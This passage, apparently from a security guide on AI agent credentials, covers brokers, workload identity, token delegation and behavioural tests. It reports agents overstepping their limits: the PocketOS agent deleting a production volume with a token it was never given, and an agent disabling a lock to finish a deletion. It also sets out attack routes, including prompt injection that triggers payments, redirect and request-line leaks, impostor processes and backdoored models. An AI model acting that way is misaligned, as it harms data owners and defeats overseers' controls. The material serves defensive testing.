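Jin and colleagues do not state how many security trials they ran. Their 95% interval for unauthorized use, 0 to 3.7%, fits about 100 trials in each condition. But these trials all repeated one scripted scenario rather than testing different attacks. The HTTP result also nearly follows from the design, since an agent that never receives a key cannot print it. The result is still useful because it confirms that the key did not come back by another route in that scenario.

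The CapSeal broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, in 500 measured trials of each. All the servers were local and the SSH figure excludes the initial login, but a delay of that size would be negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce its next step. Every legitimate request succeeded.

### What the vault probes found

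In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues probed their employer's vault in their own tenant, the part of the service reserved for their account. They set the expected result of each probe beforehand. One run used a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other used a connector for GitHub.

In the GitHub run, the agent's code requested the identity of the logged-in user without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an authenticated identity. The request the code had prepared contained no login header, so the vault must have added the key somewhere the code could not see. Across the two runs, the probes searched 20 environment variables, 12 well-known file locations and the places where cloud systems commonly mount secrets, and found nothing that looked like a credential. They also sent requests to echo services, public test sites that return whatever they receive, and the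 responses contained no key.

The FRED connector did not work because the vault was set to send the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. FRED responded that no key was present. Kenney and colleagues report this as a functional failure with a secure outcome. The failure also weakens the evidence from the FRED run, because the echo services would have given the same clean result if the vault had never attached a credential to any request. Only the GitHub run shows a working key going to its own service while other sites receive no key.

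Their search could also miss tokens in unfamiliar formats, because it looked for strings in common ones. A canary secret would allow an exact search. The tests did not cover redirects, the renewal of expiring tokens, or a service that an attacker has taken over.

### Where the healthcare company's keys lay

Maiti's strongest evidence is about the period before the sidecar was introduced. On 11 March 2026, an audit of the agents' nine virtual machines found four high-severity problems on three of them.

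One machine had 12 API keys in its `.bashrc`, a file of commands the shell runs when someone opens a terminal. The keys included a GitHub token and a credential for Amazon's model service. On that machine and a second one, any account could read the configuration file where the agent software stored its credentials. A third machine also had an Amazon key in `.bashrc`. The audit rated several other files of tokens in the agents' working folders as medium severity. The other six machines had nothing above low severity.

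Scattered keys are a problem in software generally, not only with agents. Kenney and colleagues cite the security vendor GitGuardian, which counted about 23.8 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024.

The company fixed the high-severity problems the same day by deleting the keys from `.bashrc` and restricting access to the configuration files. The medium-severity files were still open when Maiti wrote. The repairs were also incomplete. An agent running under the owner's account can still read the restricted files. Maiti mentions saving backups of the edited `.bashrc` files, which may well contain the deleted keys, and does not mention replacing any of the keys.

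The sidecar would remove the need for most of these copies. The agent sends a model request to a port on its own machine, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Maiti writes that this eliminates the whole class of exposure found in the audit, but the paper does not measure that with a second audit with the sidecar in place. Although the abstract describes the architecture as deployed, a later section lists the sidecar under "the current migration target".

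The design also leaves the agent one possible route to a credential. Maiti's list of permitted destinations for the security-audit agent includes the cloud provider's metadata service. Programs on a cloud machine can typically use this internal address to fetch a token for the machine's own account, and the sidecar would not protect that token. Kenney and colleagues tried two such metadata addresses from inside Corvic's environment, and both attempts timed out.

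### How a broker can fail

#### The destination returns the key

The echo services in Kenney and colleagues' tests were outside the connector's configured host, so they never received the key and could not return it. The tests therefore checked where the vault sends a credential, but not whether it removes the credential from responses. They did not cover the harder case, in which a legitimate destination repeats the login header in an error message or debugging page.

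Ghosh's broker tries to catch this, but such a filter can easily miss something. Ghosh tested the broker with fuzzing, in which a program generates many odd inputs to find ones that another program mishandles. An early version passed on the body of a response without searching it if the service replied with an invalid status code below 100. Ghosh fixed this fault and another that could leave fragments of a key visible when one stored secret contained another and the response arrived in pieces.

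Filters that search for stored values also cannot catch a secret that the broker has not stored, such as a new access token returned by an operation the agent may call. The broker has to withhold such operations or store the new token itself.

#### A redirect carries the key elsewhere

A redirect is a reply that tells the client to fetch a different address. A broker that automatically follows redirects with the same headers can send the credential to a host it never checked. It is safer for the broker to return the redirect to the agent and check any further request against the full policy.

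The most serious fault Ghosh found had a similar effect. The agent could open a connection to a permitted host and send a request over it whose request line named a different site. The broker checked only the connection's host before inserting the real key. A server that routed requests by the request line could have forwarded the key to the other site, while the broker's record would have shown only the permitted host.

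#### The operation is too general

A broker that will send any request with a stored key hides the key from the agent but still lets the agent do nearly everything the key allows. If the agent also chooses the host, it can have the broker send the key to an attacker. Default settings can create this problem without the user noticing. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that gives commands a placeholder and substitutes the real credential in outgoing requests. Unless the user also lists the hosts for that credential, the substitution applies to requests to any domain the agent is allowed to contact.

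#### Other programs can reach the broker

A broker that listens on a local port may accept requests from any program on the machine. Maiti describes limits on the sidecar's destinations, request rate and request size, but no check on which process is calling. Any program running in the agent's container could use the sidecar, including a malicious package the agent has installed.

Ghosh acknowledges a similar limit. The broker's control interface accepts any process that runs under the same user account, and it can also approve connections to new hosts. A program that manages agents can therefore approve its own requests if it can run shell commands as that user, so Ghosh advises running it under a different account. Zhao's broker on Linux gives each isolated environment a random token to present on every connection, because otherwise one agent could see another's connection to the broker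 and borrow its identity.

#### An attacker takes over the broker

Someone who controls the broker can use every credential it holds and probably copy them. Kenney and colleagues mention a broadly similar incident. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace them. Hugging Face did not establish that the intruder took or used every secret, but users had to treat all of them as exposed.

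Concentrating keys in a broker is still usually better than scattering them, because a broker doesn't have to follow instructions in the text it handles and has far less code than an agent's whole environment. But the broker does process hostile input, and six of the nine faults that Ghosh's fuzzing found were in the part that handles network traffic and secrets.

A company can limit the damage from a break-in by running separate brokers for staging and production and giving them short-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping keys in hardware, so that an intruder could use a key during the break-in but not take it away. Project Navi (2026), responding to NIST's concept paper on agent identity, proposes splitting the system into an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner, so that breaking into one would not automatically give an attacker all three. Jin and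 colleagues say CapSeal's guarantees do not cover an attacker with full control of the machine.

### What the broker has to pass

A company should test its own installation, because several of the failures above come from settings. The broker passes if it meets three conditions.

1. **No reusable credential is in any place the agent can read.** The tester stores a canary in the broker, runs ordinary tasks, and then searches from the agent's own account. The search should cover environment variables, configuration files, shell start-up files and their backups, the broker's settings and logs, and every response, including error messages. It should also try to fetch a token from the cloud metadata service. Placeholders and handles may appear, but the tester should copy each one to another program and confirm that it does not work there.

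2. **No unlisted destination receives a credential.** The tester runs one server that is on the broker's list and one that is not, and records everything that reaches them. The listed server must receive the canary in the correct header, which proves that the broker is working. It should then return the canary in an error message, redirect the broker to the unlisted server, and change the machine its name points to. The unlisted server must never receive the canary, and the agent must never see it.

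3. **The broker refuses every request outside its policy.** For each rule, the tester sends a permitted request and then one that differs only in the respect the rule covers, such as DELETE instead of GET, a path with dots in it, or a permission that expired a minute ago. The server's log, and not the broker's reply, shows whether the request got through. The tester should also stop the component that makes policy decisions and confirm that the broker then refuses everything.

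Every attack in these tests also has to succeed when the tester turns the relevant protection off. Zhao ran 80 attacks, including ten that tried to misuse a bound credential, and the system blocked them all. On Linux, however, an earlier round of tests had passed because a set-up mistake hid the agents' working folders, so attempts to write outside them or read credentials failed whether or not the protection worked. Zhao corrected the mistake and reported it. Turning off individual protections in the corrected system let the matching attacks succeed. CapSeal's results on unauthorized use lack this evidence.

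A broker applies fixed rules, so a tester learns more from varying a request than from sending the same one 300 times. Ghosh's 13 scripted end-to-end checks all passed, but each covers one representative case, and only fuzzing found the request line that named a second site. Nobody has yet put a capable agent inside Ghosh's system and told it to get out. A pass therefore shows only that the broker blocked the routes the tester tried, in the configuration tested. The tests need to be repeated whenever a connector is added or a rule changes.

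### Harm through permitted requests

The main objection to brokers is that an agent can do damage with a key it never sees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The payment service can identify the caller, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

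If the finance agent has permission to make payments, a broker would let this request through, and the money would leave the account even though the credential stayed secret. The request would pass because it comes from an approved caller and involves a permitted operation and a listed destination.

Hiding a credential from an agent does not prevent the agent from misusing it. In the PocketOS case, if a broker had held the company's Railway token and accepted any request to Railway's API, the agent could still have deleted the production volume. A broker that offered only two operations, adding and removing a web domain, would have given the agent no way to request the deletion. Crane wanted this limit, and a broker can impose it even when the provider does not offer it. The limit works only if the agent cannot reach another copy of the token.

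Narrow operations reduce the possible harm but cannot remove it, because a rule usually checks the form of a request, not whether the request is wise. A payment can have every required field and the wrong account number. A list of approved payees would stop that payment, and a limit on amounts would cap the loss. Free text is harder to restrict. An agent that may open issues in a public repository can paste a customer list into one. Zhao's broker scans outgoing text for keys, but that scan would miss a customer list. Ghosh describes the same limit as deciding who the agent may talk to but not what it may tell them. Ghosh adds that some permitted services fetch other addresses on request, so they can carry data to an unapproved host.

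Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, before and after adding their vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a key pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connector with too much authority. These scores are the authors' judgments of their company's product, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because the vault removes copies of the key without limiting what the provider allows the key to do.

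The objection is therefore correct that a broker does not make an agent trustworthy, but withholding the key still limits what the agent, or an attacker who controls it, can do. An agent that holds the key can make requests the broker would refuse, and can give the key to somebody else, who can use it until its owner replaces it. An attacker who controls an agent behind a broker can act only through that broker, within its rules, and only until the owner shuts off the agent's access. The benefit disappears if the company uses the broker to justify wider permissions than it would have given an agent that held the key.

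## Testing whether another process can pass as the agent

A broker applies an agent's permissions to any program it identifies as the agent. If the broker or service accepts a different program as the agent, that impostor process gets the agent's permissions without having to influence the model. To test for this, a tester needs to know what evidence the service checks and which other programs could produce the same evidence.

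### What a service recognises

A service that trusts the agent identifies it by a name, user account, process number, connection, token or key. A different program can acquire any of these.

A name is the weakest evidence, because any program can write `release-agent` in a request. CapSeal's broker ignores such names for this reason.

The operating system can report the caller's user account, which the caller cannot simply invent. But it reports the same account for every program running under it. A child process normally runs under its parent's account, so a command the agent runs looks the same as the agent itself. If the agent runs under a developer's account, the developer's editor and the install script of any downloaded package look the same too.

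A process number identifies a running program only until the process ends, after which the operating system can give the number to another process. A service that has stored "process 4120 is the agent" may then accept the wrong process, unless it also recorded when the original started. A Linux process can also replace its own program with a different one while keeping its number and start time. An impostor can therefore send a request, replace itself with the approved program before the service checks what is running, and leave a child process to collect the reply.

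A local socket is a connection point that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Some services accept any program that can open the socket, which usually means any program running under a user account that the file permissions allow. A child process can also inherit a connection that its parent has already opened. Linux then reports the parent as the caller even when the child sends the request.

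A bearer token works for any program that has a copy, and child processes receive a copy automatically if the token is in an environment variable.

A private key is better evidence than any of these, because a program can prove that it has the key without sending it. The proof is weak evidence if other programs can read the file that holds the key. An impostor does not need to copy the key if it can get the program that holds the key to sign for it.

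### Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Workload identity replaces a stored secret with evidence about the running program. NIST's concept paper suggests SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

SPIRE, which gives an AI agent its identity, consists of a central server and a helper program on each machine. In SPIRE's terminology, the helper is an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.

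1. **Registration.** An administrator creates an entry in advance. It gives an identity, such as `spiffe://acme.example/release-agent`, the machines where that identity may exist, and the properties a program must have to receive it.

2. **Machine attestation.** The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On a cloud machine it can present a document signed by the cloud provider, and on a company's own hardware it can use a security chip. The server checks this evidence and gives the helper an identity of its own.

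3. **Program attestation.** The AI agent's process connects to the helper through a local socket and asks for an identity. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and collects its properties, such as its user account, the location and hash of its program file, or the container image it runs in. (A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes.)

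4. **Matching.** The helper compares these properties with the registered entries. The process must have every property that an entry lists, but it may have others too. An entry that lists only a user account therefore matches every program under that account.

5. **Issue.** The process receives a short-lived identity document. One form is a certificate with a matching private key, which lasts an hour by default. The other is a signed token, which is a bearer credential.

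6. **Renewal.** The helper obtains a replacement before the document expires and passes it to the process. Nobody has to store a long-lived key, and a stolen document soon stops working. An impostor that can pass program attestation does not need to steal one, however, because it can ask for its own.

The quality of program attestation depends on the properties in the entry, and two common arrangements make it much weaker than it looks. Many harnesses are scripts written in Python or JavaScript. The program file that the operating system reports is then the interpreter, which is identical for every script, so an impostor script under the same account has the same location and the same hash. (On ordinary Linux machines SPIRE does not collect the location or hash at all unless an administrator turns this on.)

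The second arrangement identifies a program by its container. Every process inside the container matches, including any shell command the model requests. The command can open the same socket and receive a valid identity directly. This is correct under SPIRE's rules because the administrator registered the container rather than the harness.

### Tokens that need a matching key

A service may accept the identity document directly, but more often the agent uses it to get an access token from an authorization server. OAuth, the most widely used standard for issuing these tokens, makes them bearer tokens by default. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a way to tie a token to one key pair. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published this specification as RFC 9449.

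The program first creates a key pair. When it requests a token, it attaches a signed proof that contains the public key, and the authorization server records that key's hash in the token or in its own database. For every later request, the program must sign a new proof covering:

- the request's method and its address, without the part after a question mark
- the time and an identifier that no other proof uses
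- a hash of the access token
- a random value from the server, if the server has asked for one

The service verifies the proof's signature and checks that the method and address in the proof match the request. It also checks that the proof is recent, that the hash matches the token, and that the authorization server tied the token to the proof's key. Fett and colleagues list twelve checks, and most of the others concern the proof's format.

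This stops a thief who finds only the token, for example in a log, a chat or a configuration file. It also stops a dishonest service from using a token it has received to access another service, because it lacks the key needed to sign for the other service's address.

The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment's amount and recipient would normally be. Someone who captures a complete request, perhaps from a debugging log, could send the token and proof again with a different body while the proof is still recent. A service can prevent this by recording each proof's identifier and rejecting repeats, but Fett and colleagues make this optional.

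A service that supports both bearer tokens and DPoP must refuse a DPoP token presented without a proof. A service that does not support DPoP would presumably accept it as an ordinary bearer token, as Fett and colleagues acknowledge. The tester therefore has to try the copied token on every service the agent will use, not only on the server that issued it.

DPoP does not stop an impostor who can use the private key. Fett and colleagues write that it most likely has no feasible defence against malicious code running inside a web application's page, where the code can have the application's key sign proofs. An agent that runs shell commands under its own account has the same problem. Storing the key in hardware prevents a command from copying it but not from requesting signatures. The command could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the server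 requires its own random value in each proof.

DPoP also does not establish which program created the key pair. If an impostor obtains a token with its own key, all its proofs are valid. The authorization server therefore has to check the workload identity before issuing the token, so that only an attested program can register a key.

### The impostor tests

The tester runs these tests in a copy of the production deployment with the same accounts, containers and identity entries. The approved agent first sends a permitted request, which must succeed. The impostor then sends the same request, and the tester checks the service's log to see whether the service accepted it.

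| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | Common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token copied to another process | Gives the token, without the key, to a second program on the same machine | The service refuses the request | The service accepts the token as a bearer token |
| Token copied to another machine | Sends the request from a second machine, then tries to copy the key there too | The service refuses the request, and the key cannot leave the first machine | The key is in an ordinary file |
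| Unapproved child process | Has the agent run a small program that asks for an identity, looks for the key and tries any inherited connection | The program gets no identity and cannot make an authenticated request | The identity entry covers the whole container |
| Different program under the same account | Starts a program separately and has it contact the helper and the broker | Both refuse it | The entry or the broker checks only the account |
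| Restarted process | Restarts the agent, then starts other programs until one receives the old process number | The agent gets a new identity after fresh checks, and the other program gets nothing | The service remembers a process number |
| Modified program | Changes one line of the harness, and separately adds a plugin | Neither version gets an identity | The hash covers only the interpreter or the main file |
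| Changed tool list | Adds a tool without changing the harness | The credential stops working until someone approves the new list | Nothing compares the tools with an approved list |

To pass, the installation has to produce the expected result in every row. As in the broker tests, each attack also has to succeed when the tester turns off the relevant protection. Testing a reused process number can take a long time on a normal machine, but on Linux an administrator can lower the maximum process number so that numbers repeat sooner.

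The tests on the child process and on the shared account matter most for agents, because much of what many agents do is run other programs. If an installation runs the harness and the model's commands in one container, under one account, it will usually fail both tests. Changing the token format won't fix this. The company has to run the commands in a separate sandbox, under another account, with no access to the helper's socket, the harness's memory or the key. The harness can then still make authenticated requests, but the commands it starts can't.

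Passing the test does not rule out impersonation by an attacker with administrator rights on the machine, who can read the harness's memory and falsify the properties the helper collects.

### The program can be genuine and the agent different

Program attestation checks the harness, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the model, the instructions and the tools. The model usually runs on another company's servers, and a setting determines which model the harness requests. The standing instructions are in a text file. Tools may come from an MCP server that the harness contacts after starting. Any of these can change without changing the harness's hash, as the model did in Dhuri's experiment.

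A company can put the settings and instructions in the container image, so that changing either produces a different image. This works for files that stay fixed while the agent runs, but not for a tool description that arrives over the network or a model that the provider updates without changing its name.

The model is the hardest part to check. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove which code it ran, would give strong evidence, but most language model providers do not offer this to customers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes replaying recorded inputs through the declared model and comparing the outputs. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers, with random variation set as low as possible. On a scale where 1 means identical text, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 against its own earlier outputs, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.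 Comparisons between different models averaged 0.114.

The gap is wide enough to be useful for Haiku but not for Kimi. Zhou's pass mark of 0.10 for prose also appears to be a mistake. Zhou describes it as well above the score for different models, but the reported average for those models is 0.114. Many substituted models would therefore pass.

Zhou also fine-tuned three open models to contain hidden triggers, and replay detected at least 90% of the altered models in every configuration. The altered models' outputs scored 0.057 against the originals', lower than the average for unrelated models in the other experiment, which suggests the alterations were fairly crude. Zhou concedes that subtler ones might escape detection.

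The guarantee from replay uses the same equation as the canary test. If 50 independent prompts show no difference, the tester can be 99% confident that the outputs differ on less than about 9% of similar prompts. Zhou presents this as a limit on how much damage a substituted model can do, but it holds only if the prompts in use resemble those in the test. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in an email, so even a model that misbehaves on one test prompt in a million could misbehave whenever the attacker wants.

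### Ending access when the tools change

Zhou's main proposal concerns the agent's tools. An administrator might approve an agent that can write code and run unit tests, and the agent might later add a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate remains valid under ordinary identity systems, even though the agent can now read text from strangers and send data out. Zhou calls this "silent capability escalation".

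The proposed certificate names the model and includes a single hash of the complete tool list. For each tool, the list gives an identifier, a version, a hash of the tool's code and its permissions. Before each use of a credential, a verifier calculates the hash again from the tools the agent has now:

access is allowed only if H(current tools) = H(approved tools).

Adding a tool, removing one or changing a single line of code changes the hash and ends access until a person or organization approves the new list. New messages, memories and user preferences do not change the hash, because they affect only the agent's choice among available actions.

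To evaluate the system, Zhou built a research assistant from a coordinator and four specialist agents, using real calls to Claude. The checks never blocked legitimate work in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, so the false-alarm rate is at most 3.3% per run with 95% confidence. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute. Zhou then ran seven attacks, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, a different model and a sub-agent without a valid certificate. The system detected all seven, while the three set-ups used for comparison (no protection, OAuth 2.1 and the activity-recording standard OpenTelemetry) detected none.

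These results show that the checks work as intended, but the comparison was almost certain to favour the new system. Zhou chose the attacks and designed a check for each, while none of the alternatives compares tool lists. One attack altered the audit record, and Zhou's table lists it as not applicable to two of the alternatives because they have no such record. Another nine attacks were automated tests of individual functions, which Zhou says validate the algorithms and not their resistance to real attackers.

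The rule also depends on who supplies the current tool list. In the version of the scheme that keeps parts of the certificate private, the agent calculates its own current hash, so a modified harness could report the approved list while using a different one. A gateway that every tool call must pass through is more reliable because it can compare each call with the approved list. Zhou built a demonstration of such a gateway.

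For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the name, version and published description, so a provider can change what the tool does without changing the hash. General-purpose tools leave an even larger gap, because an agent with a shell can download and run a program without adding anything to its tool list. The PocketOS agent apparently needed no new tool to carry out the deletion, so the hash would not have changed.

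The practical difficulty is that tools change often. Zhou estimates that ten tools updated weekly would need about 520 new certificates a year, and suggests approving ranges of versions and renewing certificates automatically. Renewal takes negligible computing power, but automatic approval removes much of the protection, since an update is a good way to deliver a malicious tool. Sending a person ten approvals a week invites the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the automated tests for every update and ask a person only when a tool gains a new kind of action or permission.

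The rule is worth adopting despite these gaps, because a test result describes the agent that took the test. A company can apply the rule without Zhou's certificates. A broker or gateway can store the tool list from the test and refuse requests when the agent's tools no longer match it.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent often starts a second agent to do part of a task. The second agent is a different process that is supposed to receive some of the first agent's authority. The easy way to do this is to give it the same token, but then the service can't tell the two apart, and the second agent can do everything the first can.

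OAuth Token Exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, lets a program present an existing token to an authorization server and request a new one with a stated scope. The program can also present a token of its own to prove who is now acting. In the new token, the subject is still the user, and a separate field called `act` identifies the agent. If that agent delegates again, the next token can have the new agent in `act` with the earlier one nested inside it, which records who acts for whom.

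The scope may stay the same or shrink at each step, but it must never grow. If S₀ is the user's authority and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the scopes after each delegation, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃.

Suppose Dana, a support manager, asks an agent to refund $80 for order 4417.

| Step | Who acts | For whom | Scope | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana | Herself | Read all orders; refund up to $500 on any of them | 17:00 | 3 |
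| 1 | Support agent | Dana | Read order 4417; refund up to $80 on it | 10:10 | 2 |
| 2 | Refund agent | Dana, through the support agent | Refund up to $80 on order 4417 | 10:06 | 1 |
| 3 | Payment agent | Dana, through the support and refund agents | Refund exactly $80 on order 4417 to the original card | 10:03 | 0 |

Suppose a note on the order persuades the refund agent to pay $800, and the agent asks the authorization server for a token with that limit. The server compares $800 with the $80 limit in the token the agent presented and refuses. It would also have refused Dana $800, so a request for $300 is a better test of whether it checks the token's limit. Dana may refund $300, so a server that checked only her authority would allow the request, even though the support agent received authority for only $80.

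The payment agent probably has its own credential, because it handles refunds for the whole company. If the payment service accepts a request when either of the two credentials permits it, the payment agent becomes a confused deputy, so the service must require that both permit it. In the earlier invoice summary case, a read-only token would have carried the restriction to the payment tool even though the first agent's message left it out.

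Zhou's certificates have similar limits. A sub-agent's certificate cannot allow more sensitive credentials, more models or a higher request rate than its parent's, and it must permit at least one fewer further delegation. The verifier also checks each certificate separately, so two agents with low-level access cannot combine theirs to reach something neither may use alone.

To test a chain, the tester should have each sub-agent request a wider scope than its parent's, delegate after its allowance has reached zero, present another sub-agent's token, and use an expired parent token. The server must refuse all four attempts and still complete the $80 refund. A complete and valid chain does not show that the refund was justified or that each agent ran its declared model. Zhou points out that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run any model and sign the result. If an agent in the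 middle of the chain cannot be checked by replay, replaying the later agents shows only that they processed their inputs correctly, not that those inputs were legitimate.

### Transaction Tokens and the agent drafts

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) applies token exchange to calls between programs inside one organization. When a request arrives from outside, the receiving service exchanges the request's access token for a signed token that describes this one transaction. The new token identifies the user and can include details such as an action and a quantity, which no later program can alter without invalidating the signature. It should last minutes or less, and the draft's example token lasts six minutes.

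The draft requires that the new token's scope be no wider than the original's, and that the token service refuse the request if it cannot determine the original scope. But the scope does not narrow at every step, because each program normally passes on the same token unchanged. Dana's payment agent would therefore receive the same scope as her support agent. Narrowing it requires a replacement token, which Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow but discourage, because replacing a token can defeat the purpose of keeping it constant. A replacement must preserve the chain of programs that requested tokens, but the draft does not define how.

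The draft also allows a token to outlast the token it came from if the organization's policy permits it. A company that wants the falling expiry times in Dana's example has to set that rule itself.

Transaction Tokens do not stop impostors either, because a program that copies one can use it until it expires, unless the receiving service keeps a record of the transactions it has already processed. Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid programs from authenticating themselves with these tokens and recommend key-based methods, for which SPIFFE can supply the identity. A chain therefore needs both a token that describes the transaction and separate proof of which program is presenting it.

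DPoP is a published standard, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft was still at version 11 in November 2026. The OAuth working group had agreed on it and planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December. A separate draft from April, the IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it. An agent that operates independently may leave out the second field, so a service can't always use it to find a responsible person.

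Participants at the IETF's November meeting were still discussing more basic matters, including OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan (2026), who describes that discussion in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that the field has not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running copy of it. The difference matters for Dana's request because two copies of the refund agent may be working for different managers at the same time. NIST had asked in February whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task.

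Flanagan also objects to giving every service the full record of who acts for whom, because services could combine these records to track a person's activities. The payment service needs to check that the refund agent has authority to pay $80, but it may not need a record that Dana gave that authority, as long as the company can find out later.

Until the drafts are finished, a company can build a chain with OAuth Token Exchange and DPoP. Token Exchange leaves the scope of a new token to the authorization server's policy, so the company has to write the rule against wider scopes and test it.

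## Testing how the agent behaves with real authority

A payment agent can keep its credential secret, prove its identity and stay within its token's scope, and still refund $80 to the wrong customer. The earlier tests would not catch this, because they check for a leaked key, an impostor or a request outside the rules. To find out how often an agent's permitted requests do harm, a company has to give the agent authority over a system that works like production and record what it does.

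### Three causes of the same deletion

Suppose Acme asks an agent to remove last year's test accounts from its customer database, and the agent deletes the accounts of 4,000 real customers. Three different failures could have caused this, and the server's log would look much the same for each.

The agent may have followed a hostile instruction. Someone outside the company wrote in a support ticket that a customer group was obsolete, and the agent read the ticket and deleted the group.

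It may have made a mistaken assumption. Two groups had similar names, and the agent picked one without checking what was in it.

The agent may instead have pursued the task beyond what Acme authorized. A lock prevented the deletion of any account with an open invoice, so the agent switched off the lock and ran the command again. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

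Acme would need a different repair in each case. It could keep outsiders' text away from an agent that can delete things, give the groups clearer names, or take away the agent's power over the lock. Acme can't choose the right repair from the number of bad deletions alone, so the test needs separate tasks for each cause. One incident can also have two causes. For example, the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and it used a token that nobody had given it for the job.

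### Building the test environment

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* recommends testing on a copy of the agent's architecture, tools and data flows. The copy has its own memory, tool addresses and credentials, and network rules block every path from it to production.

Testers should not trim the agent's permissions for safety, because the test is meant to show how the agent behaves with those permissions. If the production credential can delete a customer group, the test credential must be able to delete one in the copy of the production system. The test credential must also include any excess permissions that nobody has removed from the production credential. The data should be fake but plausible, with duplicates and half-finished orders, and the tester should restore it after every trial.

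Production also fails in ways a fresh copy does not. Logins expire, search results lag behind the database, and a service may time out after it has already made the change. An agent that retries a refund after such a timeout, without checking whether the first one went through, pays twice. The tester should trigger these faults on purpose and keep a schedule of them so someone else can repeat the trial.

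Before the first trial, the tester has to use the agent's own account to confirm that it cannot reach any real system. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases where this went wrong. In evaluations built by an outside partner, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.

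Smaller faults can distort the result without endangering anyone. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from running OpenAI's models against a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a fault in the router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, a step the designers had meant to require.

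### Four kinds of task

#### Injected instructions

The tester places hostile text wherever an outsider could put it, such as a support ticket, a supplier's invoice or the description of a third-party tool. Some trials should contain no instruction, only false data such as a stranger's bank account number on an invoice. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from malicious data, such as a false value in a payment field, because malicious data can cause harm without the agent obeying anyone. As in the phishing tests, each hostile document needs a harmless counterpart that contains a legitimate request.

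#### Ambiguous names

The tester creates two resources with easily confused names, such as the customer groups `trial-2025` and `trials-2025`. One contains test accounts and the other contains people on a free trial, and a single read-only query shows which is which. The agent passes if it runs the query or asks the user, and then deletes the right group. If the tester swaps the contents at random between runs, an agent that always picks the same name will be wrong about half the time.

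#### A blocked task with a tempting way round

In this test, the authorized route fails and an unauthorized one works. The agent might find a stray token like those in the canary test, a colleague's open session, or a safety check it can edit. The unauthorized route has to work in the copy, because an agent that is blocked there too may never show what it would have done next.

The tester should vary how explicit the prohibition is. In some trials, the agent is told that the action is refused and workarounds are forbidden. In others it gets only an access error, and in others it has to infer from common sense that the route is forbidden. Some trials should have no legitimate solution, so that the only right response is to report failure. This matters because AISI has found that near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules.

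#### A stop order midway

The user tells the agent to stop when it is partway through 200 record updates, and the tester counts the changes that reach the database afterwards. Timing matters, so separate trials should send the stop order between two steps, during a long-running command, after the agent has passed work to a sub-agent, and after it has scheduled a job for later.

An agent may stop late because its harness held the stop order until the current tool call returned. The tester therefore records both when the user sent the order and when it entered the model's context. The agent passes if, after receiving the order, it starts no new change, cancels what it delegated or scheduled, and correctly reports which updates it had completed. It should not undo those updates unless the user asks, because a reversal is another change to live data. Restarting the agent the next morning shows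 whether it resumes the job by itself.

In some trials, the words "stop all work" should appear in a customer's email. An agent that stops work in response has followed an injected instruction, which means any customer could halt it.

### What to count

Before the trials, the tester writes down what the agent may do in each task. Four measures then describe each batch.

- **Task success** is the share of trials in which the systems end in the state the user asked for, with nothing else changed.
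- **Unauthorized attempts** is the share of trials in which the agent tries at least one action beyond its written authority, including any that a control blocks.
- **Completed harm** is the share of trials in which something changes, leaks or stops working that should not have, whether through an unauthorized action or a permitted mistake.
- **Stopping and asking** covers how often the agent pauses when it should, how often it pauses needlessly, and whether it waits for the answer.

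The gap between attempted and completed harm shows how much the company depends on its controls to prevent harm. If the agent tries to switch off the lock in 12 of 200 trials and a broker refuses 11 times, the harm rate is 0.5%, but the company is relying heavily on one rule in the broker.

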